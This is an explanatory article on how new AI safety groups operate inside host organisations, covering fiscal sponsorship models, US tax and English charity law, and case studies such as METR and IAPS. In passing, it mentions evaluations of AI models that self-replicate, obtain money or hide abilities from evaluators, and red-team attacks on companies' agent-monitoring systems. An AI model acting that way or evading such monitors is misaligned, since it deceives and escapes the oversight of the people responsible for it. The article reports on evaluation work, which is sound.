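# Hosted research programmes as a temporary arrangement for new AI safety organisations

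## What a hosted research programme is and why new groups start as one

A hosted research programme is a research group that has its own name and leaders but operates inside an established institution, its host, and is not, or not yet, a separate organisation. The host employs the staff, holds the money and is legally responsible for what the group does, while the group's leaders run the research day to day.

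Many organisations in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, began as part of a host organisation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started inside the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, spent its first months under Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that also hosts outside projects. All three are now separate organisations.

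### Terms

A hosted programme usually lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, employ people, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Universities and incorporated charities have legal personality, but an informal group of researchers does not. If the researchers later set up an organisation and the host transfers the programme's people, money and property to it, the transfer is called a spin-out.

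Hosts can be universities, research nonprofits or fiscal sponsors, and a research nonprofit can also act as a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for a project, usually for a percentage fee. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI safety nonprofit that sponsors a handful of outside teams, the sponsor holds the funds, issues the contracts, files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. In what US lawyers call Model A, the project is part of the sponsor, while in Model C it is a separate party that receives grants from the sponsor.

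The word "sponsor" causes confusion because universities use it for nearly the opposite role. To a university's research office, the sponsor is whoever pays for the research, such as a government agency, a foundation or a company. A fiscal sponsor need not give any money of its own, and it takes a cut of what others give. "Research funder" is a clearer name for a body that pays for research. Timaeus, for example, is a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). When it announced itself in October 2023, it had a $142,000 grant from a research funder, and it had a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, to hold the money.

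### Four arrangements that look similar

A grantee is an organisation that receives money and stays legally separate from the giver. Timaeus had become one by January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) reports that the foundation awarded $1,557,000 to Timaeus Research that month for operating expenses. The funding no longer went through an intermediary.

A subsidiary is a separate legal entity that has an owner. After Google bought the London company DeepMind Technologies in 2014, DeepMind continued to sign its own contracts and employ its own staff, but Google controlled it through its shares. A Model A programme, by contrast, is not a separate legal entity, so it has no owner.

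Under a commissioned research contract, one organisation buys a piece of work from another. Open Philanthropy, a large research funder now called Coefficient Giving, has commissioned reports on global health from Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy set the questions, the researchers remained employees of Rethink Priorities, and each arrangement ended when they delivered the report.

A permanent university centre or laboratory is the hardest arrangement to distinguish from a hosted programme. In 2025 the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn's grant process recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, with Cornell University as the recipient. On paper this matches a hosted programme, since the university takes the money and employs the people. The difference is that a professor's laboratory is expected to stay at the university, while a hosted programme is expected to leave.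 Expectations can change, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which spent 19 years at Oxford, fits neither description neatly.

### What a group cannot do alone

A new research group that has found a willing funder still needs a way to receive the money. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* notes that some grantmakers will pay only organisations with US public charity status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to Ashgro, the same restriction shuts small projects out of donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. A member of the group could accept a grant personally if the funder allows it, but in some countries the tax office may treat it as income and take a good part of it.

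A group that does not exist in law also cannot employ anyone, so it cannot run a payroll or provide benefits. One of the founders would have to hire the others personally and carry the liability. Work visas are harder still, because governments want an established employer to vouch for the applicant. Becoming a legal entity does not solve this immediately. Timaeus was receiving grants in its own name by April 2025, but when it advertised for researchers to start that month, it offered remote work and said that it intended to sponsor visas in the future. Renting an office is also difficult, because a landlord needs a tenant who can sign a lease and be sued. *Announcing SparkWell* lists a co-working space among the projects that joined SparkWell, a sponsorship programme, and such a project can hardly begin without a lease.

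A host removes all these obstacles because it already has everything the group lacks. It receives the grant, employs the researchers, sponsors their visas and signs the lease. Rethink Priorities, for example, employs people through its US and UK entities, and in other countries through an employer of record, a firm that formally employs staff where the real employer has no legal presence. It also does the bookkeeping, runs hiring rounds and books venues. In return, the projects it hosts accept its employment rules, including its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest.

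The founders could instead set up a charity at once. In the United States, this is easier than sponsors tend to suggest, at least for very small groups. A group that expects to take in no more than $50,000 a year can apply for tax-exempt status on a short form, and recognition typically follows within months. But $50,000 does not cover one researcher's salary for long. A group with several staff has to file the full application and set up accounts, insurance, payroll and a functioning board while its founders are trying to start the research. Chris Akin, Apollo Research's chief operating officer, credits Rethink Priorities with letting the group launch far sooner than it could have alone. His claim is plausible, but it comes from a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' own website, which is a reason for some caution.

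Firms such as Impact Ops sell accounting, recruitment and similar services to nonprofits that already have a legal entity or have decided to create one. They save founders time but, unlike a host, do not let a new group operate under their legal entity.

### Kinds of host in AI safety

Universities are the oldest hosts in the field. They give a programme an academic affiliation and access to libraries and students, but the programme has to follow their rules for hiring and spending.

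Research nonprofits make up a second group, and their staff usually understand the work they are housing. The Alignment Research Center housed the team that became METR. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, took in the Safe AI Forum, which runs meetings between Chinese, Western and other scientists on extreme AI risks. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the sponsorship began in 2023 and both sides always meant it to be temporary. FAR.AI announced the completed move in May 2025, although another page on its site, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024. Such differences in dates are common because the new entity, the staff and the money rarely all move on the same day. A research nonprofit can also develop a programme internally. In 2023, Rethink Priorities turned its AI governance department into a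 think tank with its own name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The third group consists of charities that host projects as their main business or as a distinct line of it. Ashgro takes only AI safety projects. In a job advertisement, it describes its work as handling accounting, grants, expenses and HR for projects that it houses within its own charity. SparkWell is run by Anti Entropy, a nonprofit that specialises in operations. In *Accelerate your nonprofit’s path to impact*, Anti Entropy promises that projects will leave as independent entities within 24 months. Convergence Analysis falls between the second and third groups because it runs its own research and hosts a few teams on the side.

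Fees vary considerably between hosts. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue and SparkWell 7 per cent, while Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* gives 14 per cent as the usual starting point for new projects. On a budget of $1 million, these fees range from $50,000 to $140,000 a year. The services also differ. Rethink Priorities offers recruitment, event planning and management training as well as a legal home, so its higher fee might be cheaper for a project that would otherwise hire an operations manager.

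LawZero is harder to classify. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the Montreal nonprofit in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. LawZero (2025) states that it was incubated at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and that Mila remained its "operating partner". But incubation does not necessarily involve fiscal sponsorship. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and other donors gave money during the incubation phase, and the announcement does not state whether Mila held that money or employed the team of more than 15 researchers. Starting under a host did not prevent LawZero from later securing a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

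The groups founded in 2026 show no single pattern. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, left to start a nonprofit called Resolution with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus. Neither Resolution's launch post, *Sequent scale and automation*, nor its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a host. The second describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and reports that it was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. A group with that much money can pay for its own administration. It may also have helped that Timaeus already had a corporation and had earlier been hosted by Ashgro, so part of the founding team had been through hosting before.

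Even well-funded groups may use a host. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use, launched in May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year. Its first new employee, Geoffrey Fowler, described it as "under the umbrella" of Common Sense Media, a children's media charity (quoted in Gruber, 2026). A group of that size could afford its own lawyers and accountants. Common Sense Media presumably adds its name and its standing with parents, which take longer to build than a staff.

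Launch publicity is often a poor guide to a new group's legal form, and the name on the grant agreement is better evidence. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of AI companies, as a nonprofit institute. That phrase could equally describe an incorporated charity or a project inside another charity.

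### How common hosting is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists both the organisation that applied and the charity that receives the money for each grant. It covers $34.33 million of recommended funding, all from Jaan Tallinn. The two names differ in somewhat more than a third of the 88 entries, even without counting university groups. Ashgro is a recipient in eight entries, including one grant it shares with another charity. Rethink Priorities receives $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $325,000 for the Centre for AI Security and Access. METR, GovAI and Timaeus all appear under their own names, as expected of groups that have left their hosts.

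The list slightly overstates how common hosting is, because an organisation outside the United States may be a full legal entity at home and use an American charity only to collect American donations. The list also covers only one funder's portfolio, and a funder that prefers small, early projects will deal with more hosts than other funders.

Rethink Priorities has the most detailed figures for a single host. Its Special Projects programme opened in July 2022. The charity's tax return for 2023, which Impala's *Rethink Priorities* reproduces, counts 71 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship and 12 supported projects, with $5.1 million in direct project costs in 2023 alone. Rethink Priorities' own page now carries totals to the end of 2025:

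| | To end of 2023 | To end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 71 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 12 | 15 |
| Direct project costs | $5.1 million (2023 only) | $19.7 million (all years) |
| Project staff taken on | 71 | 114 |
| Visa sponsorships | 20 applications | 32 successful |

The two sets are consistent. Over two years, 124 more groups expressed interest, but the number of supported projects rose by only three. Demand clearly exceeds what this host takes on, though by how much is uncertain, because the expression of interest form takes only five to ten minutes and many of the groups may have had no funding. The programme had a team of five at both dates, which probably limited how many projects it could support. Ashgro works on a comparable scale, with revenue of $4.2 million in 2024 according to Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*. These sums are small next to Resolution's grant,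 but they paid for the first year or two of groups that are now important in the field.

When Rethink Priorities invited projects for 2024, it said that founders would keep their autonomy and decision-making authority, while the host would provide operational support, fiduciary oversight and its tax-exempt status. Fiduciary oversight is a duty to ensure that charitable money is spent properly, so the host must be able to refuse a payment that the founders have decided on. It is not obvious how the founders can keep their authority and the host can fulfil its duty when the two disagree.

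Hosted groups tend simply to declare that they are independent. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and whose fiscal sponsor is a charity called Aspiration, says it does not let funders or affiliated institutions dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. That may well be how the institute works, but it leaves open what Aspiration could do if it objected. Irving used "independent" even more loosely in *Reflections on AISI*, where he wrote that the AI Security Institute's work is sometimes good because the institute sits within the UK government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation. The institute is part of a government department, so he can only have meant the freedom its researchers have in practice. Whether that kind of freedom is enough, and whether a group can be independent at all while another body is legally responsible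 for it, depends first on who holds legal control.

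## Who has legal control of a hosted programme

Legal control of a research group depends on who employs the researchers, who owns the money and the results, who pays if someone sues, and who can shut the group down. In most hosted programmes, the host fills all of these roles. But some legal forms divide them among different parties, and a programme's leaders can have far more power under one form than under another that looks the same from outside.

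The usual names for the US forms come from Gregory Colvin, a San Francisco charity lawyer who classified them by letter. *The Use of LLCs in Fiscal Sponsorship* (Chiodini and Colvin, 2011) compares Model A and Model C with a newer form in which the host owns a company that runs the project. University centres are a fourth form, and their rules vary more from place to place.

| | Model A | Model C | Company owned by the host | University centre |
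|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the staff | Host | Grantee | Company | University |
| Owner of donated money | Host | Host, until it pays a grant | Host, or the company if a foundation pays it directly | University |
| Owner of the results | Host | Usually the grantee | Company | University, though authors usually keep copyright in papers |
| Liability for the work | Host | Grantee | Company, with rare exceptions | University |
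| Who can close it | Host | Grantee | Host | University |

### Model A: the project is part of the host

Legally, a Model A project is no different from anything else the host runs. An article in Business Law Today warns lawyers that a founder who enters such an arrangement gives up legal control to the host's board. The board usually delegates day-to-day management of the project to the founder, but it can give the job to someone else.

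Donors may never hear that a sponsor has replaced a project's leaders. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent* explains that people normally restrict their gifts to a project's charitable purpose and very rarely to the individuals who run it, so the sponsor does not need to notify them, just as any charity does not when it changes its staff. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* gives the example of a community garden that becomes the "Urban Agriculture Program" of a foundation. If the foundation's board is unhappy with the programme's direction, it can make whatever changes it sees fit.

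Since the project is part of the host, it cannot sign a contract with the host. The founders therefore form a steering committee, whose only job is to sign and enforce the sponsorship agreement. Its members are often the same people the host employs to run the project, which Business Law Today calls tricky to explain to clients. But without a committee or some other party to the agreement, the founders have no legal standing to sue if the host breaks its promises. Some Model A sponsorships begin without a written agreement, which may leave no clear promises to enforce.

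Rethink Priorities and Ashgro, going by their own descriptions, both seem to work on this model.

### Model C: the project is a separate grantee

A Model C sponsorship begins when a person or an organisation applies to the sponsor. The sponsor checks and approves the applicant in advance, and the two sign a grant agreement. Donations for the project go to the sponsor, which keeps them in a restricted fund and pays them out as grants. The grantee then reports on what it spent. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, anyone who raises money for the project must act as the sponsor's agent. If the grantee raises the money for itself, the sponsor only passes it along, and the donors lose their tax deduction.

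The grantee employs its own staff, usually owns its results and carries the liability for its work. The host is responsible for how it chose and paid the grantee. It cannot close the grantee down, but it can stop paying. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, a sponsor can do this if the grantee has broken the agreement or if the sponsor has reasonable cause to believe that the money would go to non-charitable ends. Chiodini and Colvin add a third ground, that the sponsor no longer believes the grantee can run the project. Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, according to the Northeastern guide, and a grantee on those terms would run short of cash quickly in a dispute.

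Founders keep the most control under Model C but lose much of the reason for having a host, because the grantee has to handle its own payroll, visas and lease. A host can also offer these services, but Business Law Today warns that doing so makes the host more likely to be held responsible for the grantee's liabilities. The model works best for a group that has already incorporated and needs to rely on a host's tax exemption for the months before it gets its own.

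### A company that the host owns

Chiodini and Colvin designed the third form, which they call Model L, for projects that could bring large claims against the host. In their example, a group of teachers want a community foundation to take on summer camps for poor children. One serious injury could cost the foundation a great deal, so it creates a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC) to run the camps. An AI safety host might consider the same form for a team whose findings could provoke a lawsuit.

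The company counts as part of the host for US income tax, but under state law it is a separate legal person that employs people, signs contracts and owes its own debts. Foundations can pay grants to it directly, so the project can keep its own relationship with its research funders. In 2011 it was unclear whether individuals could deduct gifts made directly to the company, but according to the later article in Business Law Today, they can.

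The founders can sit on the company's board of managers and may look independent, but the host, as the sole owner, can remove the managers at will. It can also dissolve the company and take whatever is left. The host has a financial reason not to run the company from day to day, however. A court may disregard the company's separate legal status and make the host pay its debts if the host takes part in daily control, mixes its money with the company's, ignores legal formalities or leaves the company with too little capital.

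Founders are in a particularly weak position under this form, because the only parties to the agreement are the host and a company the host controls. Chiodini and Colvin suggest naming the founders in the agreement as third parties with their own right to end the sponsorship and move the project. They also suggest adding a key-person clause to the grant agreements. Such a clause typically lets a funder stop paying if certain people leave. They consider the form impractical for small projects, since the company has to keep its own books, hold formal meetings and, in some states, pay its own taxes.

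### The university centre

Legally, a university centre resembles a Model A project. It is not a separate legal entity, the university employs its researchers, and the funder contracts with the university even when the centre's director wrote the application and is named in the grant as principal investigator. Universities usually claim their staff's inventions, and often their software, while authors keep the copyright in their papers and books.

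The main difference from Model A is that a university has more layers of authority. A fiscal sponsor's board may discuss a hosted project by name at every meeting, whereas a university's governing council rarely discusses a single centre. Practical authority over the centre lies with a head of department, a faculty board and the offices that approve contracts and appointments. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. A centre's director may have good relations with the university's leadership and still be unable to hire anyone because a faculty committee objects.

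Academic freedom has no real equivalent in the other forms. Academic staff at English universities have legal protection against losing their jobs for putting forward unpopular opinions, and tenure gives many American professors similar protection. But these protections belong to individual scholars and do not give a centre a right to exist. Researchers on short contracts can rely on them only until the contract ends.

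### Why US hosts have to keep control

A donor gets no charitable tax deduction for giving to a group that is not a charity. If the donor instead gives to a charity and tells it to pass the money to that group, US tax law treats the charity as a mere conduit and the gift as a gift to the group, unless the charity controls how the money is used. *Conduit Organizations* (Huetter and Brockner, 1996), a training text for Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff, summarises the court cases in one test. The charity must have full control of the donated funds, and discretion over their use, so that it can ensure that they serve its own charitable purposes.

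In *Peace v. Commissioner* (1964), a couple gave money to a mission with four particular missionaries in mind. The mission put all such gifts into a common pool and paid each missionary according to need, and the Tax Court allowed the deduction. In *Davis v. United States* (1990), parents paid money into the bank accounts of their two sons, who were serving as missionaries. The church supervised the sons' work closely, down to their dress and daily schedule, but it never held the money, and the Supreme Court refused the deduction. Close supervision of the work therefore does not make up for a lack of control over the money.

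Charging a fee does not help either. In *Graves v. Commissioner* (1994), parents paid a foundation their children's exact school fees plus 15 per cent, and the foundation paid the schools and called the payments scholarships. It never refused a "scholarship" to a child whose parents had paid. The Tax Court disallowed the whole deduction, including the 15 per cent.

Private foundations, which pay for much AI safety research, have a similar problem. If a foundation earmarks a grant to a sponsor for an outside project that is not a public charity, the tax rules treat the grant as if the foundation had paid the project directly. The foundation must then carry out extra checks and reporting or pay a tax on the grant. Chiodini and Colvin again advise that the sponsor needs full discretion and control.

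A charity may still support organisations that are not charities. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) concerns a charity that gave part of its funds to organisations without tax exemption. The charity kept its own exemption because it paid only for specific projects that furthered its own purposes, kept control and discretion over the use of the money, and had records showing that the money had gone to charitable ends. Colvin traces Model C to a 1966 ruling, which lawyers for the United Jewish Appeal had spent years negotiating so that American donors could pay for schools in Israel.

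In *National Foundation v. United States* (1987), the court considered how much control is enough. National Foundation was a charity that ran and funded a wide variety of projects, most of them suggested by its donors. The IRS argued that it was a conduit, but the court rejected that argument, according to *Donor Control* (Shoemaker, Kawecki and colleagues, 1999), an IRS training text. The IRS's *Donor-Advised Funds Guide Sheet* (2008) explains what persuaded the court. The foundation turned down any project that did not meet five standards: a charitable purpose, a reasonable budget, adequate funding, competent staff, and work that the foundation could monitor and supervise. Its standard agreement also gave it control of all donations and let it reject any donor's request. The case was mainly about donors rather than researchers, but it bears directly on hosting because one of the five standards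 was that the foundation could supervise each project.

The wording of the documents matters a good deal. In 1997 a judge denied tax exemption to the Fund for Anonymous Gifts, whose trustee had to follow the donors' conditions, including how to invest. The founder then deleted the offending terms, and an appeals court ruled for the fund, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court approves exemption for anonymous gift fund* reported.

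Good documents are not enough if a sponsor doesn't follow them. The usual warning is Private Letter Ruling 201138050, from June 2011, in which the IRS refused tax exemption to a US organisation that collected money for a single foreign school. The organisation had promised in writing to investigate each recipient and check how the money was spent, but its board never met, outsiders could sign its cheques, and it had no records of any investigation or monitoring. The law firm Adler & Colvin described the ruling as a lesson for Model C sponsors, although a private letter ruling is the IRS's answer to one taxpayer and others cannot rely on it as precedent.

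Tax Notes' *IRS Denies Exempt Status to Organization Supporting Foreign School* (2012) reproduces a second letter with very similar facts and more detail. That organisation had sent more than $275,000 to its school. When the IRS asked about two outsiders who had signed cheques, the organisation replied that only members of its governing body would sign from then on, but then submitted further cheques signed by one of the two outsiders. EY (2018) reported another refusal to accept a charity that sent money abroad without controlling its use.

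These were extreme cases, and a sponsor with a finance team and a working board is very different from the sponsors involved. But Adler & Colvin point out that friendly organisations easily fall into the same habits. A sponsor that rents a room to its grantee can easily think a chat in the corridor is enough to replace a written report. Many people in AI safety know one another well, so hosts in the field are probably more prone to this than most.

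### Trustees' duties in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the host keeps control because of the duties of charity trustees, the people who govern a charity. The regulator, the Charity Commission, tells trustees in *The essential trustee* (2018 version) that they have independent control over their charity and legal responsibility for its management. They decide together what the charity will do, and must do what they "(and no one else)" decide will best enable it to carry out its purposes.

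The Commission counts as trustees the members of whichever body has ultimate responsibility under the charity's governing document, whatever their title. A hosted programme may call a group of respected outsiders its board, but if the programme has no legal personality, that board has no legal entity to govern. Legally, the host does the research through its employees, and the host's trustees are as responsible for that research as for everything else the charity does. They may delegate decisions to the programme's director, but they must ensure that the director answers to them. They must also be able to explain how the research serves the host's purposes, so a charity with narrow purposes may be unable to host AI research.

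Trustees can spend restricted funds only on the purpose they were given for. If a funder has paid for work on deception in AI models, the trustees cannot spend the grant on general overheads or a different subject, and in some cases trustees who do so have to repay the money themselves. But unless the funder's terms name the team, the restriction covers only the subject, and the trustees may assign the work to other researchers.

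A host's trustees probably cannot promise never to interfere. Rollits' *Funding non-charitable organisations* describes a dispute over a related promise. After an investigation that ended in 2014, the Charity Commission wanted the grant-making charity JRCT to promise not to fund a group called Cage in the foreseeable future. JRCT at first refused, arguing that this would fetter its trustees' discretion. JRCT's argument is not a court ruling, but it applies equally to a promise to support whatever a programme chooses to study. Similarly, ICAEW's *Registering and operating a charity* says that trustees of a charity with close links to a non-charitable organisation must be able to show that the other organisation does not control their decisions on services or funding.

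An English charity can also use something like Model C. In June 2026 the Charity Commission's *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant-making* confirmed that charities may fund organisations that are not charities if they have a written agreement, check the recipient and monitor the grant. The guidance itself, *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, calls for more checks when the recipient is not a charity. Withers' *Charity Commission issues new grant making guidance* concludes that the legal position has not fundamentally changed.

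### Is independence under a host only delegated?

These rules support an argument that a hosted programme is never independent in its own right:

1. The host must keep control of the programme's money for the arrangement to be lawful.
2. Whoever keeps control can overrule the programme.
3. So the programme has only the independence that the host delegates to it, and the host can withdraw it.

If the programme is not itself a charity, the host must keep control of the money. A group with its own tax exemption can buy bookkeeping from another nonprofit and still make all its own decisions. Stephanie Petit, Colvin's co-author on later work, contrasts this arrangement with Models A and C, in which the sponsor is "in the driver's seat".

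But US tax law requires only that the host be able to refuse spending and that it check where the money went. The host does not have to choose the research questions. Donors suggested most of National Foundation's projects, and the court still found that the foundation was in control, because it was free to refuse them. A host could approve every study its programme proposed and stay within the law. Tax law would not require it to stop a lawful, charitable study, though it could choose to. English trustees have less freedom to defer to the programme, because they must act on their own view of what is best for the charity. If they sincerely believe that a study will damage the charity, they cannot simply leave the decision to the programme.

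A host's power to overrule the programme depends on what it controls. In Model A, the host controls the money, the staff and the results, so it can overrule the programme. Terms that protect a research agenda may require the host to consult the programme or give reasons first, but the host can give up only some of its control. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the conditions that a sponsor must not accept from a donor include a duty to keep employing particular people when that would conflict with the sponsor's interests, and the loss of the sponsor's right to end the sponsorship. The same objection would presumably apply to a promise to the founders that had the same effect.

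The argument fails in Model C, where the host controls a fund and the grantee controls the research. The host can refuse the next payment, but it cannot give orders to the grantee's staff, and the grantee's independence never came from the host. Financial dependence is still serious. If the host's fund is the grantee's only income, a refusal may end a study as surely as an order would. But the grantee still has its staff, data and name, and can immediately look for another funder.

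A contractual right to leave is harder to reconcile with the argument. Business Law Today recommends a clause that lets the steering committee move a Model A project to another tax-exempt charity. This is compatible with the host's duty to keep control because the money stays with a charity. The committee can also enforce the clause in court, so the host cannot withdraw the right at will, as it could a power it had merely delegated.

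Colvin's account of the Save the Manatee Club shows what can happen without such a right. In 1992 the club, a project of the Florida Audubon Society, wanted to become a separate charity. The society replied that the club was part of it and had no legal ability to leave. The club became independent only after years of litigation.

Even with a good exit clause, the host can stop a study immediately while the programme stays there, and the committee's remedy is to move the project elsewhere some months later. The argument therefore holds for Model A programmes, although a host that withdraws independence may lose the programme. That risk gives the host a reason for restraint, particularly if it values the programme's fees or reputation.

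### What happens when the board cancels a study

Suppose six researchers in a hosted programme are testing whether a company's AI model hides its abilities from evaluators. A foundation has given $600,000 for "research on deception in AI models", half of which is unspent. The host's board fears that the company will sue, so it tells the programme to drop the study.

If the programme is a Model A project, nobody in it can lawfully refuse. The director can argue, but the order comes from the director's employer, which could dismiss the director for ignoring it. In England, the trustees would breach their own duties if they let the director carry on against their decision. The remaining $300,000 is still restricted, so the host cannot put it into its general budget. The host can give the money to another of its teams that works on deception, or offer to return it. If the steering committee has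 an exit clause, it can give notice and look for another charity to take the project. The transfer will need to include the data, which belong to the host. If there is no exit clause, the researchers can resign and start again elsewhere, but without the data or the money.

A Model C grantee can refuse, because its own board decides. The staff continue the work on whatever cash the grantee has. The host may then hold back the $300,000, but it needs a reason that fits the grant agreement. Fear of a lawsuit is a weak reason, because the grantee has not diverted any money or become unable to do the research, and the company would normally sue the grantee, not the host. The grantee could threaten to sue for the payment, but its chances would be uncertain. The host must by law have real discretion over the fund, and a court would be reluctant to order a payment that the host had honestly judged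 improper. Most grantees would probably look for another funder instead.

The managers of an owned company can refuse the host's order, but the host can replace them with managers who will pass it on to the staff. If the foundation's grant agreement has a key-person clause, removing the founders may allow the foundation to stop paying, so the host has to consider that first. The host's board would also have less to fear from a lawsuit, because the owned company is normally responsible for its own debts. But if the host intervenes in even a single study, the AI company's lawyers can more easily argue that the host and the owned company are really one organisation.

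At a university, the order would probably come from a head of department or the research office. A professor with a permanent post can keep thinking, writing and lecturing about the question despite the order. But the professor cannot make the university sign a contract or pay for computing, or stop it from assigning the other five researchers to other work. The professor's best option may be to find another university that wants the project and ask the foundation to move the grant there, which generally also requires the first university's cooperation.

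## What independence can mean under a host

People can mean several things when they call a research group independent. A group is legally independent if it is an organisation in its own right and no other body can overrule or replace its board. It is financially independent if it could survive the loss of any one source of money, and operationally independent if it can hire and spend without anyone's permission. It is intellectually independent if it chooses its own questions and methods and decides what to publish. A group may also be free of conflicts of interest, meaning that nobody who shapes its research gains or loses by the results.

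An outsider can test for each kind, though some answers are much easier to find than others.

| Kind of independence | Question to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does the group have its own registration, and can another organisation replace its board? | Charity and company registers, the recipient's name on grants |
| Financial | Could it pay its staff for a year if its largest source of money stopped? | Accounts, annual reports, funders' grant lists |
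| Operational | Who signs employment contracts and approves payments? | Job advertisements, the sponsorship agreement |
| Intellectual | Has it published something that its host, its funder or the company it studies would have preferred to keep quiet? | Publications, confidentiality terms |
| Freedom from conflicting interests | Does anyone who decides on the research work for, own part of or hope for money from an organisation that it affects? | Board lists, staff biographies, conflict-of-interest policies |

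The legal test is the quickest because anyone can look up a registration. GovAI's *Team*, for example, lists a US tax number and a UK company number. The question about the board matters because subsidiaries are registered too. GovAI's UK company has its own company number, but GovAI's US charity controls it.

A group that publishes findings that embarrass its host evidently had the intellectual freedom to do so. The absence of such publications is harder to interpret, because it may reflect interference, caution or a lack of embarrassing findings. Outsiders can usually find no trace of a study that a host stopped at the proposal stage.

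### What a silo secured for ARC Evals

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The project worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether AI models could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and copy themselves. According to an early ARC Evals web page, Elizabeth Barnes ran the project and it was "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

A silo restricts who knows what. An AI company that shares an unreleased model wants as few people as possible to know about it, and ARC's other researchers did not need to know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) still uses the word in this sense, describing six levels of confidentiality from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

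The arrangement probably also gave Barnes's team considerable everyday freedom, because colleagues who do not know a project's details are poorly placed to interfere with it. But it did not change who had authority over the project. ARC was still its legal home, and an employer can close a team even after agreeing not to read its files. The separation also did not extend to ARC's chief executive, Paul Christiano, who advised the project, as did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

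The tightest limit on what the team could publish came from the AI companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the team's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. The team had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the models' release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. If ARC Evals had been a separate charity at the time, it would presumably have faced the same terms.

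### METR after it left ARC

According to METR's *Updates*, the plan to leave ARC dates from September 2023. On 4 December 2023 the team announced its new name and said it was becoming a standalone nonprofit.

That settled METR's legal status but not whether it was independent of the companies it evaluated. Anthropic had promised to have an independent external organisation assess its models, and one online commenter doubted that METR qualified. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was then co-chief executive, had recommended $1,515,000 in funding for ARC in 2022. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The commenter admitted, however, that no other candidate looked better placed.

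None of these links gave Anthropic a say over METR's findings. They would matter most if METR had depended on Open Philanthropy to survive, which does not appear to be the case now. METR currently names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but not Open Philanthropy. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. One donor may still give most of the money, so an outsider would need to know the amounts to apply the financial test properly.

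METR's need for access is a more serious problem than its old ties to a funder. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as one example. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make its work much harder by withdrawing that access.

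METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about how METR's need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the decision to offer them a "silent exit option". METR sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits after they commented. It also left out some details that supported its main claims without marking each omission in the text. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that the missing material would not have changed their overall impression.

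But METR does publish findings that companies might prefer to keep quiet. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. It published a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. These reports are good evidence that METR reaches its conclusions independently. It is less free to choose its questions, because neither exercise could have happened if the company had refused access.

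### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

METR left its host before outsiders began to question its independence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said it was independent while it was still part of Rethink Priorities, the host that had created it. On its governance page, IAPS describes itself as accountable to Rethink Priorities' board and dependent on the host's operations department. In the next paragraph, it calls intellectual independence one of its core values.

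The two statements are consistent if a core value is a commitment about how IAPS behaves. IAPS explains the value mainly in terms of funding. It takes no money from for-profit organisations and refuses any funding that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. It can keep both promises whichever board it answers to.

They would be inconsistent if IAPS meant that nobody could overrule its researchers. Rethink Priorities' board has that power, so IAPS has only the independence the board gives it. To know how the board uses its power, readers would need a statement from Rethink Priorities. It could, for instance, publish a policy that its board does not review IAPS's findings before publication, and list the circumstances in which the board would step in. The board could later change this policy, but publishing it would make any interference easier to notice.

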